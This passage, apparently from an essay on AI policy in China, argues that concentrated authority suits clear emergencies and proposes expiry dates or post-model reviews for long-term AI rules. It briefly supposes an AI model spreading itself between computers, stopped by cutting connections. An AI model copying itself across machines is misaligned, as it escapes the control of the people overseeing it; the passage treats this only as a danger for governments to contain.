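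Concentrated power therefore helps most when the danger is clear and the remedy is simple, such as cutting connections to stop a model from spreading between computers. It helps much less with a rule that must last for years while the technology changes. An adviser could propose that such a rule expire on a set date or be reviewed after every major new model. Officials could then change it on schedule without anyone having to tell Xi that he had made a mistake.
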